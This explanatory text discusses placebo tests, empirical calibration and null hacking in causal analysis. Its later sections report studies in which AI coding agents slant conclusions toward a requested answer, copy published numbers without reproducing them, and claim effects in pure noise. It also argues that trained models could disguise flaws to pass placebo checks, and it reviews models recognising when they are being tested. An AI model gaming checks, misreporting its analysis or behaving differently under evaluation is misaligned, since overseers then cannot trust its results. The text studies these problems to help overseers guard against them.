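Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Limitations of Empirical Calibration of p-Values Using Observational Data*, object that calibration works only if the bias in the real estimate comes from the same distribution as the biases in the control estimates, which is not guaranteed. For example, doctors might prefer this painkiller for patients with a history of ulcers because they think it is gentle on the stomach. Those patients bleed more often anyway, and doctors may have had no such preference for any of the eight control drugs. If this preference alone produced a relative risk of 2.2, the calibrated p-value would be about 0.015, and a harmless drug would look dangerous even after calibration.

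The correction can also err in the opposite direction. If the painkiller study were free of bias, the correction would subtract a bias that wasn't there and hide a real increase in risk. In simulations, Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen found that mild departures from the assumption could make the calibrated test too cautious, while severe ones could make it produce too many false alarms. Calibration could also greatly reduce the chance of detecting a true effect. They concluded that it was too early to use calibration routinely.

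Schuemie's group replied the same year in *Robust Empirical Calibration of p-Values Using Observational Data* that no single control needs to have the same confounding as the real question, as long as its bias could plausibly be another draw from the distribution of the controls' biases. An ordinary p-value relies on the stronger assumption that the bias is exactly zero, and results from the controls regularly contradict it.

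The loss of power is a weaker objection to calibration than it sounds, because a significant result becomes stronger evidence of a real effect. If the painkiller's bias comes from the invented distribution of biases for the eight drugs, an ordinary test would detect a true relative risk of 1.5 about 88 percent of the time, but would also raise a false alarm for 35 percent of harmless drugs. Calibration cuts these figures to 37 and 5 percent. A significant result then multiplies the odds of a real effect by about 7 instead of 2.5. A regulator who would rather investigate ten harmless drugs than miss one dangerous one might still prefer the ordinary test, but should know its error rate.

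The objection about resemblance is harder to answer. Schuemie and colleagues can set one control aside, fit the distribution to the others and check whether the calibrated test behaves properly on the one left out. This shows that calibration works for questions like those on the list, but not that the painkiller question is like them. Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen showed that calibration can fail when the real question is different enough from the controls, and they acknowledged that nobody knows how often real studies differ that much. Achen and Bartels had the same kind of dispute with Fowler and Hall over whether Texas could stand in for New Jersey.

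An analyst can narrow the gap by choosing controls closer to the question. Keeping the painkiller and changing the outcome, for example to ear infections or sprained ankles, preserves any general differences between people who take it and people who don't. It won't reveal a tendency to prescribe the drug to patients with ulcers, because ulcers don't affect the risk of these outcomes. Using a whole distribution of controls therefore still depends on the shared-bias assumption.

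### Fitting the placebo and the real estimate together

Empirical calibration estimates bias from a long list of controls, but many studies have just one or two placebo estimates, and researchers usually look at them only briefly. In *Placebo tests deserve a model, not just a glance* (August 2026), Miha Gazvoda proposed putting the placebo and real estimates into one Bayesian model. The statistician Andrew Gelman then discussed the proposal on his blog under the same title.

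Gelman points out that biomedical researchers tend to subtract the placebo estimate from the real one, while economists who call the same comparison a placebo test tend to ignore the placebo estimate unless it is statistically significant. Full subtraction doubles the variance if the two estimates are equally noisy, which is a waste when the placebo shows little sign of bias. Gelman recommends subtracting only part of the placebo estimate.

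A *multilevel model* can determine how large that part should be. It treats the biases in different comparisons as draws from a common distribution and estimates how widely they vary. In the simplest version, the real and placebo analyses have the same bias, which comes from a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation τ. If the placebo estimate has standard error s, the model subtracts this fraction of it:

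fraction = τ² / (τ² + s²)

For illustration, we assume that the earlier estimates of −12 percent for asthma and −4 percent for urinary infections have independent errors, each with a standard error of 4 points.

| Treatment of the placebo estimate | Effect on asthma | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it, since it isn't significant | −12.0% | 4.0 |
| Subtract all of it | −8.0% | 5.7 |
| Subtract part, with τ = 3 points | −10.6% | 4.7 |
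| Subtract part, with τ = 10 points | −8.6% | 5.5 |

The 95 percent interval runs from about −20 to −1 percent with τ = 3, but includes zero with τ = 10 or full subtraction. The estimate is more precise with τ = 3 because the model assumes that a bias of more than 6 points is unusual, and so treats most of the apparent fall in urinary infections as noise. If the real study has a bias of 10 points, perhaps from a ward closure unlike anything in the other comparisons, the model will subtract too little and its interval will be too narrow.

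Researchers can estimate τ from the data if they have repeated the comparison many times. Gelman had earlier used such a model on an experiment with chicken brains, in which each of many real exposures had its own sham exposure. If the sham results vary no more than expected by chance, τ must be small and subtracting them mostly adds noise. The health department has only one city and one placebo outcome, so it would have to base τ on outside knowledge, perhaps on how the same method performed in other cities. Gelman admits that he has no good example of how to do this for a single study.

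A reader commenting on Gelman's post objected that a corrected estimate still needs a test. An analyst who sees trends diverge before a policy can subtract the divergence, but then has to show that the corrected method would have worked in even earlier years. Any correction made there would need its own check.

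## When the analyst chooses the tests

A passed placebo test is more convincing when readers can see every test the analyst ran. Analysts usually choose the tests themselves, and they want null results. *Null hacking* means choosing or adjusting placebo tests until they show no effect. It is the reverse of *p-hacking*, in which researchers try different analyses until the main result is statistically significant.

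### One pass out of ten

Suppose the asthma estimate for the low-emission zone is biased, and the analyst tests ten placebo outcomes, each with power 0.8. The biased analysis has a 20 percent chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, it has an 11 percent chance of failing all ten (0.8¹⁰), so an analyst who plans to report a single pass will have one to report 89 percent of the time. A sound analysis will almost always pass at least one test too, so the reported pass multiplies the odds that the analysis is sound by 1/0.89, or about 1.1.

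| Tests run | Chance that a flawed analysis passes at least one | One reported pass multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.75 |
| 2 | 36% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 49% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 89% | 1.1 |

Reporting several passes is more convincing than reporting one, but less convincing than it looks. A flawed analysis passes five or more of the ten tests only 3 percent of the time, so five passes picked from ten multiply the odds that the analysis is sound by about 30. A reader who thinks the analyst ran only five tests would multiply those odds by 2,418. If the other five tests failed, the full record should instead divide the odds by more than 400.

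Searching for a test that the estimate passes is less effective when the tests all detect the same flaws. In the earlier example, each test detected general flaws, such as a ward closure, 98.75 percent of the time, and none could detect one flaw in five. Ten attempts would then produce at least one pass for an estimate with a general flaw only 12 percent of the time, and one pass picked from ten would still multiply the odds that the estimate is sound by 3.4.

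An analyst can also pick a single weak test, which a flawed analysis will usually pass. Requiring an equivalence test prevents this, but the analyst can still run several and report one that passes. If a biased study has a 5 percent chance of passing each test, it has a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. A reported pass then multiplies the odds that the study is unbiased by 2.5 instead of 16.

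### The failures missing from economics journals

Economists already had evidence of p-hacking in main results. *Methods Matter* (Brodeur, Cook and Heyes, 2018) examined 13,440 hypothesis tests from 25 leading economics journals and found that selective publication and p-hacking were a substantial problem. It also found that the credibility of a significant result depended heavily on the research method.

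Dreber, Johannesson and Yang (2023), in *Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals*, checked whether researchers under-report statistically significant placebo results. If every published placebo test examined a true null and researchers reported all their tests, 5 percent would be significant at the 5 percent level, half of them in the same direction as the main result. Significant results in that direction are the most damaging, because they suggest that the method would have produced the main finding even without a real effect. The team preregistered their analysis plan and collected 377 papers published in 11 journals between 2009 and 2021. They excluded synthetic control studies, where a placebo ranking has a different purpose.

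On average, 1.29 percent of a paper's placebo tests were significant in the direction of the main result, about half the expected 2.5 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from about 0.9 to 1.7 percent. In the opposite direction, 1.82 percent were significant, a shortfall that chance could explain. Counting both directions, 3.1 percent were significant, compared with an expected 5 percent. Dreber and colleagues published the study in *Economic Inquiry* in 2024 with the same main result.

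If every study were sound, these figures would mean roughly half of the significant placebo results in the embarrassing direction were not published. The true share is probably higher, because some studies must be flawed. If one study in ten were flawed and placebo tests had power 0.5, then 9.5 percent of all placebo tests would be significant. A published rate of 3.1 percent would then mean that about 70 percent of the significant results were unpublished.

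Between 98.9 and 100 percent of authors concluded that their placebo tests supported the design, depending on how the team classified four ambiguous papers. The team left one further paper out of this count because its authors argued that the placebo estimates supported the design, since they were not significant, but that their wide confidence intervals did not.

Dreber and colleagues could not tell whether authors had left out failed tests or journals had rejected papers that reported them. The explanation affects how much evidence a published pass provides. Suppose every author runs one test with power 0.8 and reports the result, and journals reject every paper whose test fails. The journals would contain no failures, but a pass would still multiply the odds that a paper is sound by 4.75, because editors would have rejected most of the flawed papers. If authors instead ran ten tests each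 and reported one that passed, the journals would also contain no failures, but a pass would provide almost no evidence.

Strict journals would also reject good papers. The median paper in the study reported eight placebo tests. If the eight are independent and each has the usual size of 5 percent, a sound study has about a one in three chance of failing at least one. *Sniff Tests as a Screen in the Publication Process: Throwing out the Wheat with the Chaff* (Snyder and Zhuo 2018) examines nearly 30,000 such checks. Snyder and Zhuo call them sniff tests partly because the standards for passing are informal, which also lets authors explain a failure away. An author who knows that one failure could get a sound paper rejected has a reason not to report it.

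### Seven ways to build a synthetic control

The freedom to choose also affects the ranking tests that synthetic control studies use for their main results. The analyst wants the treated place to stand out, so there is a temptation to p-hack. A formula picks the comparison places, but the analyst chooses which earlier outcomes it has to match. Supporters of synthetic control had hoped that using a formula would make the method less open to p-hacking.

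Ferman and colleagues compared seven common ways to match on earlier outcomes, such as using every year, only the odd-numbered years, or just the average of all years. They simulated data with no treatment effect and ranked the treated unit among the placebos under each choice. With 12 earlier periods, at least one of the seven gave a result significant at the 5 percent level in up to 14 percent of simulations. Seven independent tests would have done so in about 30 percent. The seven results are therefore correlated, and choosing among them raises the chance of a false positive at most about as much as running three independent tests.

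A longer record hardly helped, as the false-positive rate was still about 13 percent with 400 periods before the intervention. Most of the remaining problem came from choices that match only the average or only three particular years, because these don't use the extra detail in a longer record. Excluding them greatly reduced false positives when the record was long. Requiring a good fit before the intervention was not enough, because several choices could fit well and still disagree about the effect.

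Ferman and his co-authors also tried the alternatives in three cases from two published studies, including the study of California's tobacco programme. One result held under every choice, one was significant only under some, and one was significant throughout but at different levels. They recommend matching on many earlier outcomes and reporting several versions. An analyst can avoid choosing among the versions by combining each place's results into one number, for example by averaging its error ratios, and then ranking the places once.

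### What AI analysts do when the request names an answer

An AI agent can search through models much faster than a person. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two agents, Claude Code and Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 research teams had already studied using the same data. Each agent did the analysis 20 times from scratch. Claude Code estimated an average of 53 models per attempt, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of the human teams. Most estimates in all three groups were not significantly different from zero, but about a fifth were significantly negative, so anyone who wanted to report that immigration reduces support could have picked one of those.

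In one variation, the agents received instructions stating that they believed immigration strongly reduces support. This seemed to change some of their modelling choices. Claude Code included more countries, for example, although no single change was statistically detectable. The average estimates barely moved, and the agents declared the hypothesis supported only slightly more often. Claude Code did so in 5 of 20 attempts instead of 2, and Codex in 4 instead of 3. Human teams with anti-immigration views had reported somewhat more negative estimates than neutral teams.

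In another variation, the agents were told to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code then declared support for it in 18 of 20 attempts instead of 2. The share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19 to 26 percent, so most of the change was in how it described its results. Codex declared support in 5 attempts instead of 3.

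Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change mainly to plans that no longer specified what would count as support. Judging by their counts, though, a rule written by the agent also offered little protection. With neutral instructions, 11 of the 20 plans stated a rule, and none of those 11 attempts declared support. With the instruction to select favourable results, 8 plans stated a rule, but at least 6 of those 8 attempts declared support anyway. Some of the rules were lenient, and some conclusions didn't mention the rule. Only 2 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with 10 under neutral instructions.

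The experiment didn't involve placebo tests, but "the placebo tests support the design" is the same kind of verdict. A health department should therefore ask for the placebo estimate and its confidence interval, and apply its own threshold.

How openly someone asks for a result may also matter. A page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, summarises an experiment by Asher and colleagues (2026), who ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex on four published papers that had found no effect. When asked directly for significant results, both agents refused and called it misconduct. In the immigration study, Claude Code complied with a request that sounded more respectable because it mentioned only "analytically defensible approaches". The two experiments used different models and data, so the wording may not be the only reason for the difference.

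*Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) tested whether a simple hint about the desired result would change models' estimates. Allen and Peterson simulated hospital prices before and after a merger that raised average prices by about 4 percent by the end of the period. The increase began gradually, so a competent overall estimate would be closer to 2 percent. They gave the data to 14 models. One request asked the model to determine the effect, and another began, "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices". That hint strongly reduced the estimates from several of the newest models in the study, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The downward shift matters for placebo tests because the person asking usually hopes for a null result.

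Allen and Peterson also report that the models that were most accurate under neutral instructions tended to shift their estimates the most when the instructions weren't neutral. This finding is less certain because they divide each shift by the model's neutral estimate. A 2-point drop counts as 100 percent for a model with a sensible neutral estimate of 2 percent, but only 10 percent for one with an inflated estimate of 20 percent. A score that combined methods and accuracy also fell most for the best models, but their scores had the most room to fall.

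The hint changed estimates here but hardly changed them in the immigration study. One likely reason is that Alizadeh and colleagues looked at every model an agent ran, whereas Allen and Peterson looked only at the one estimate in its answer. A hint can change which estimate an agent reports without much changing the full set of estimates it produces.

An agent may also report an expected result that its analysis never produced. In *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues included ten tasks in which missing data or code made a published result impossible to reproduce. Claude Code and Codex recognised this every time when they had only the replication files. When they could also read the published paper, Claude Code was right 63 percent of the time and Codex 90 percent. The researchers think the agents tended to copy the number in the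 paper. Every placebo test has an expected result, so an overseer should check that the agent ran it.

AI-written papers could show whether agents underreport failed placebo tests, as economists seem to. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* links to an analysis of 651 papers that AI agents wrote without human guidance for the Social Catalyst Lab's APE project, all estimating causal effects from real data. The analysis examines whether the agents p-hack and studies the rhetoric of their papers. Someone could also count the significant placebo tests in these papers, as Dreber and colleagues did for the journals. If the project had also kept every agent's session records, comparing the tests run with the tests reported would show how many the agents left out, which nobody can do for the economists.

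### Rewarding a method for passing

Selection picks from analyses that already exist. A developer can also train an AI by scoring its analyses, and the score could include placebo test results. Training then adjusts the model so that high-scoring analyses become more likely. None of the experiments above trained an AI this way, so the rest of this subsection is argument, with invented numbers.

Training of this kind could help. In flu vaccine research, for example, an AI rewarded for finding no vaccine benefit before the flu season might learn to look for records of frailty.

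The reward doesn't correct flaws that the tests can't detect, such as ignoring the new asthma clinic. The AI may also learn to pass the tests without fixing flaws they would otherwise detect. Suppose a ward closure makes urinary infections appear to fall by 12 percent, with a standard error of 4 points. The analysis fails the placebo test about 85 percent of the time. If the AI learns to halve all its estimates but still reports a standard error of 4, the analysis fails only about 18 percent of the time. The ward closure still biases the analysis, which now also reports a true 12 percent fall in asthma as 6 percent.

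The outcome depends on whether repairing a flaw is easier than disguising it. To account for a ward closure, the AI has to obtain and interpret hospital records, but it can halve an estimate with one line of code. It might also learn to pick weak tests, or to recognise a placebo question and answer it from general knowledge. Adding positive controls to the score would penalise halving, because the halved estimates would understate known effects, but positive controls wouldn't reveal the asthma clinic either.

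Suppose that out of 100 methods, 50 are sound, 40 have flaws that a placebo test nearly always detects, and 10 have flaws that it can't detect. If an overseer runs one test and keeps only the methods that pass, about 83 percent of the methods kept are sound.

If training repairs 20 of the 40 detectable flaws and disguises the other 20, the number of sound methods rises from 50 to 70. But flawed methods now pass as often as sound ones, so a method that passes has only a 70 percent chance of being sound. Training would have to repair about 33 of the 40 flaws to bring that chance back to 83 percent. An overseer who saw the pass rate climb from 58 to 95 percent could not tell from that figure whether the AI had learned to repair flaws or to disguise them.

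In synthetic control, analysts can check the fit in years they did not use to choose the weights. The same idea applies to placebo tests.

### Ways to restore the value of a pass

*Preregistration* means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the results. Dreber and colleagues suggest it for placebo tests, along with registered reports, where a journal decides whether to accept a paper before the researchers collect their data. They say both are hard to apply here because most placebo tests use existing records, so nobody can be sure the researchers hadn't already looked at them. Complicated data can also make it hard to specify a sensible placebo test in advance. According to several studies they cite, economists often depart from their plans without saying so.

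A department has more control over an AI agent than a journal has over an economist, because the department can withhold the data until the agent has filed a plan. Withholding the data is less useful with famous public datasets, whose results the model may have seen in training. The plan also has to be specific. *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues), an earlier version of the immigration study, reports that Claude Code's plans had a median length of 1,090 words, compared with 151 for the human teams. The agent's plans implied about 20 models per attempt, but it ran 53. A useful plan would state the placebo outcomes, the threshold for passing and what the agent will do if a test fails.

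If the department chooses the tests, the analyst can't search for one that passes. The analyst should first hand over the final code, including the rules for selecting data and calculating standard errors. The department then picks the placebo outcome and reruns the code. A flawed analysis that would pass two of ten possible tests has a 20 percent chance of passing, instead of near certainty, and a pass again multiplies the odds that the analysis is sound by 4.75. The department could even draw the outcome at random from a list, as long as someone other than the analyst wrote the list.

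The analysis code has to stay fixed once the test result is known. Otherwise, an analyst can keep adjusting the method until it passes, instead of searching for a test that it passes. The department can also bias the result, because officials who championed the zone have reasons to prefer an easy test. It may be better for an auditor to choose the test. Whoever chooses needs enough medical knowledge to pick an illness that the zone doesn't affect.

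A *log of every run* lets readers count the failures, and the software described on PyPI shows how they could use one. In its example, the treatment has no effect, but the best result from 25,920 defensible analyses of the data has a p-value of 0.001. The software repeated the same search on 200 other datasets with no effect and estimated a 64 percent chance of finding a result at least that significant, which is the p-value for the search as a whole. An auditor could measure null hacking in a similar way, by adding a known bias to simulated data, repeating the analyst's whole search for a passing placebo test, and counting how often it succeeds. In the example with ten independent tests, the search would succeed 89 percent of the time.

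The department's own computers should keep the log, since an agent could leave things out of its own account. The log also has to cover every session that had access to the data, or someone could run ten sessions and submit only the log of the one that went well. Even a complete log doesn't record what the analyst already knew. An analyst who has read about the ward closure can avoid hospital outcomes without first running a test on them.

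*Held-back tests* are placebo cases whose results neither the analyst nor the training process has seen. Each should be used only once, because the analyst can use what a failure reveals to adjust the next attempt. Suppose the analyst submits up to five versions of a flawed method to a held-back test with power 0.8, stopping at the first pass. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 67 percent, so a pass multiplies the odds that the method is sound by only 1.5. Revealing only "pass" or "fail" makes it harder to adjust the method to the test, because the analyst doesn't learn which way the estimate was off, but it doesn't prevent repeated attempts.

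After training, the kind of test the overseer has held back also matters. If an AI has learned to pass on ten placebo outcomes from hospital records, whatever hides its errors on those will probably hide them on an eleventh. A pretend zone in another city or a known effect would be a harder test, because it is less like the cases that earned the reward. But good cases of this kind are scarce, and each gives full-strength evidence for only one decision. An overseer who has 20 and uses one on every routine report will have none left when an important decision depends on the result.

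## Putting placebo tests to an AI's counterfactual claims

An overseer can run a placebo test on an AI's analysis or on the AI itself. If the AI supplied data and code, the health department can rerun the low-emission zone analysis on a case with no effect. If the AI supplied only a judgment, the department can ask it other questions with known answers, but must then argue that the AI's errors on those questions resemble its errors on the asthma question.

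Claims about an AI's own behaviour are easier to check than claims about what would have happened in 2024 without the zone, because researchers can't rerun 2024 but can edit a prompt, run the model again and observe the counterfactual. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Would This Change Your Answer?*

### Rerunning the code and rerunning the agent

If the department has the data and code, it can freeze the pipeline, including the threshold for passing, and run it on urinary infections or on a city without a zone. The theory from the earlier sections applies whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Unless someone has written in a special case for the test, the code processes urinary infections the same way as the original outcome.

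However, rerunning a frozen script doesn't test how the AI arrived at it. Suppose the zone had no effect, and the AI tried versions of the analysis on the asthma records until one showed a significant fall. Because the AI chose that version for its result on asthma, it may still give a false positive on urinary infections only the usual 5 percent of the time. To test the search too, the department has to give the AI the urinary infection records with the original instructions and let it start again.

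In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) reran a whole agent this way. They used GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, and 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether schools with fewer students per teacher get better results. To create a version with a known answer, they shuffled every column separately, which destroyed all relationships between columns. The agent analysed the real and the shuffled version of each dataset 100 times, answering each time on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They counted a "yes" as well supported if the average answer on the real data was reliably above 50 and the answers on the real and shuffled data overlapped by less than 20 percent.

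Five datasets passed both checks, and the school dataset passed only the first. Its average answer was 56 on the real data and 17 on the shuffled data, but the answers on the real data varied so much that the overlap was 28 percent. The other five failed both checks, which is less of a concern because the agent's average answer on their real data was already a "no". Relying on one run is a greater danger, because a single run could produce a "yes" for any of the 11 datasets.

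On shuffled data the average answers ranged from 7 to 32, so the agent usually gave the right answer. Rewolinski and colleagues found that when it gave a strong "yes" to pure noise, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. Running a frozen script on the shuffled data would not have revealed that the agent was choosing among tests in this way.

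Shuffling is seriously limited as a placebo test because it removes confounding along with any real effect. It satisfies the no-effect assumption perfectly but breaks the shared-bias assumption. An agent that mistook every ward closure for the effect of a policy could do very well on shuffled records. The department should therefore also rerun the agent on the real records of a city without a zone, where wards still close and populations still shrink.

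### A convincing answer that would have appeared anyway

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, give a general argument for testing the whole procedure. Let T mean that a claim is true and C mean that it looks convincing. As with a passed placebo test, seeing a convincing claim multiplies the odds that it is true by:

Pr(C | T) / Pr(C | not T)

True claims usually look convincing, so a convincing appearance is strong evidence only if false claims rarely have it. Generative AI makes false claims look convincing more often, because developers train it to produce output that people find plausible.

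Their main example is reconstructing what a person saw from recordings of brain activity. An image generator can produce a realistic picture with almost no information from the brain. In their illustrative figures, genuine reconstructions look realistic 95 percent of the time and spurious ones 90 percent, a ratio of only 1.06. A harder test is to use the reconstruction to identify the true image among 100 candidates. If genuine reconstructions succeed 90 percent of the time and spurious ones 1 percent, the ratio is 90.

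"Phantom evidence" is their name for the difference between the evidence people think they have and the evidence they do have. It could mislead the health department. Doctors expected the zone to cut asthma by 10 to 15 percent, and the AI's figure was 12 percent. A random whole number between −50 and 50 would fall in the doctors' range only 6 percent of the time, so the agreement looks impressive. But if the AI names a figure in that range for 90 percent of clean-air policies that do nothing, the department has overrated the evidence by a factor of 15.

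Selection weakens this evidence just as it weakens a reported pass. In Kamitani and Shirakawa's illustration, false claims look convincing 2 percent of the time and true ones 90 percent, so one convincing output multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 45. Picking the best of 20 independent outputs raises the rate for false claims to 33 percent and reduces the multiplier to 2.7. They therefore require a negative control to go through the entire procedure, including the rule for choosing which result to report, because a control that tests only a single output would measure the 2 percent rate instead of the 33 percent rate.

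They also argue that work done after the data are collected, such as a clearer chart or a more fluent explanation, can't add information about whether the claim is true unless it brings in something new, like a record of ward closures. Asking a second AI to grade the report doesn't help much if that AI sees only the report and shares the blind spots of the AI that wrote it.

Kamitani and Shirakawa admit that the mathematics is ordinary Bayesian reasoning and that some fields may have no good negative controls. The false rate depends on which false cases someone picks, so a report should name them. For example, an AI could be right about every unrelated illness but wrong about every city with a ward closure. Their slogan that "evidence lives in the denominator" needs care, because true claims don't always look convincing, and positive controls are needed to measure how often they do. *Phantom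 Evidence* is mostly an argument, and its main example comes from the authors' own field and partly from their earlier work. But an overseer can measure its central quantity, the false rate, by counting how often an AI claims an effect where there is none.

### What agents report when there is nothing to find

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made-up records of 100 people filled with random numbers. When asked for interesting patterns, it reported that better-educated people had fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). When asked whether the analysis was robust, it noted that it had run about 25 tests and withdrew the finding. A fresh session with the same data then reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men. Two sessions are too few to estimate an error rate.

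In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave each agent 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors. The agent had to decide whether it could forecast better than the historical average. This task involves prediction rather than cause and effect, but the correct answer is known. In 110 datasets, no predictor was related to returns, and in another 80, one predictor explained 1 percent of the variation.

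Liu also tested the agents with an added sentence instructing them to claim success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5 percent level after accounting for every specification they had tried. The table shows results for three commercial agents and a conventional regression test adjusted for multiple comparisons. The multiplier is the share of real signals found divided by the share of false claims.

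| Analyst | False claims | Real signals found | A claim multiplies the odds by | False claims with the 5% rule | Real signals found with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | 2.2 | 3% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 59% | 3.0 | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 71% | 1.7 | 1% | 15% |
| Conventional test | 8% | 56% | 7 | – | – |

In an earlier set of runs without the rule, Sol made false claims in 16 percent of the null datasets and Terra in 44 percent. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model that anyone can download, made false claims in 35 percent and found only 44 percent of the real signals, so its claims were very weak evidence of a real signal.

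The commercial agents differed from the conventional test mainly in accepting weaker evidence, which nobody had told them not to do. When Liu loosened the test until it made as many false claims as each agent did, the test and the agents found real signals at similar rates, so the agents were not necessarily poor analysts. The null datasets happened to contain more misleading predictors than usual, so the false-claim rates may be somewhat high.

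The extra sentence made a positive claim much more informative. For Opus, the multiplier rose from about 2 to about 16, although the true false-claim rate could be as high as 8 percent, which would make the multiplier closer to 6. The extra sentence also made a negative answer less informative. With the rule, Sol missed 94 percent of the real signals, so its failure to find one is hardly evidence that there was none.

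A hint about the expected answer also had a large effect. On a separate group of datasets, some with a signal and some without, Opus claimed success 32 percent of the time when told that forecasting was very unlikely to work, and 61 percent when told that earlier research had found a genuine signal. The rate rose from 19 to 59 percent for Sol and from 34 to 87 percent for Terra. Rewolinski and colleagues also used leading statements, among other changes to the wording and the data, and found that the kind of change explained only about 2.5 percent of the variation in answers. They instructed the agent to base its answer on statistical significance, which may have reduced the effect of the leading statements.

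A placebo question therefore has to use the same wording as the live one. If the department writes "we expect the zone to have reduced asthma" in the live question but asks neutral placebo questions, it may underestimate the false-claim rate.

There is less evidence on real experiments. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, summarise two comparisons. In one, covering 70 American studies, GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects (0.85) but were too large. In the other, simulations replicated only about half of the effects from 11 experiments in behavioural economics. Neither comparison gives a false-positive rate for experiments with no true effect. A model could achieve a high correlation and still predict a small effect in every such experiment. Researchers could estimate this rate fairly simply by collecting large experiments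 with precise null results, published after a model's training data end, and counting how often the model predicts an effect.

### When there is only a judgment to test

If the AI supplies no code, a placebo question tests how the AI answers questions. The shared-bias assumption then has to hold between questions, meaning that whatever would make the AI wrongly claim that the zone reduced asthma must also make it wrongly claim effects in the placebo questions.

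The assumption that a system makes its predictions in a fixed way is harder to defend for a language model than for code. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) extends the logic of placebo tests to an algorithm by choosing something that the algorithm should not be able to predict well. It can rely on the algorithm working in a fixed way, but a language model may use different methods for different questions. On asthma, it may compare the city with a neighbour and overlook a ward closure, whereas on urinary infections it may simply answer from medical knowledge.

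An AI may reason differently each time it is asked the same question. In Liu's study, two runs on identical data reached different conclusions 12 percent of the time for Opus, 15 percent for Sol and 20 percent for Terra. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), which used four models and three datasets, found that independent runs often reached opposite verdicts on whether the data supported a hypothesis. Assigning the AI a confirmation-seeking persona instead of a sceptical one raised the share of supportive verdicts by 34 to 66 percentage points.

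The department can deal with random variation by asking each question several times. Rewolinski and colleagues found that 5 to 10 runs were enough to classify 8 of their 11 datasets reliably, but the closest case took about 100. Repetition doesn't help if the AI consistently uses one kind of reasoning for placebo questions and another for live ones.

The department also can't just ask the AI how reliable its answer is. Rewolinski and colleagues had a second agent review each analysis and estimate how often a repeat would give a more positive answer. On shuffled data, the correlation between its estimates and the actual frequencies in the repeats was only 0.18.

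### Recognising the test

An AI might also recognize that a question is a test. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness* and have studied it mostly because a model that behaves well only during tests would make safety evaluations unreliable.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier study in which nine leading models judged which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests. The best overall score was 0.83, meaning that the model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. The best score rose to 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of six models with public parameters, with scores above 0.7. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict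 on a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs mentioned too often that it was being tested.

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses a list of three clues that models mention in their reasoning: artificial names, questions from well-known benchmarks, and signs in the request of what the person asking wants. As its title indicates, larger models depend less on format and more on context. Tidying up a placebo's layout is therefore less likely to hide it from a larger model.

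The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between awareness of being tested that comes from the environment and awareness that comes from the task. Testers can make an environment more realistic by copying real files and tools into it, but a task nobody would seriously set still looks like a test. For example, it would be strange for a health department to ask how much the low-emission zone changed admissions for urinary infections, even in a realistic email.

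None of these studies measured whether a model can pick out placebo questions among live policy questions. They mainly show how well models can spot a test when asked to, and a model with that ability may not use it while answering. But a model can also answer a placebo question correctly without suspecting a test, as long as it sees that the answer is obviously "none".

### Remembering the outcome

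An AI's judgment about a placebo date may also rely on memory. If the department asks about a pretend opening in January 2022, the AI may remember from its training data the city's later admissions, or that the zone really opened in 2024. It could then answer correctly without the reasoning it needs for a recent event. Placebo dates are always earlier than the real one, so memory will tend to make the AI do better on placebo questions than on live ones.

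The evidence on how much memory matters is inconclusive. In *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, Koyun (2026) gave language models the registered plans of clinical trials and asked them to predict the difference in outcome between treated and comparison patients. The training data for one model, Llama 3.1 70B, end in December 2023, and 152 of the trials finished and reported after that. Telling this model which drug a trial tested reduced its error by only 1 percent in those 152 trials, compared with about 10 percent in the others. Memorised results would produce that pattern. But the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from a drop of 24 percentage points to a rise of 6, and a second version of the prompt, which included some text from the posted results, showed no drop.

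One remedy is to ask only about events after the training data end, but there are few such events for new models. Koyun's main test set had no trials late enough for Claude Sonnet 5 and only five comparisons late enough for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Liu instead disguised the data by rescaling the series and sometimes reversing their signs. This was a sensible precaution, since Opus could recall some historical returns without any tools.

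### A question that changes more than the treatment

Some placebo questions are hard to recognize as placebos. Gui and Toubia gave a language model one, though they did not use that term, and the model failed it.

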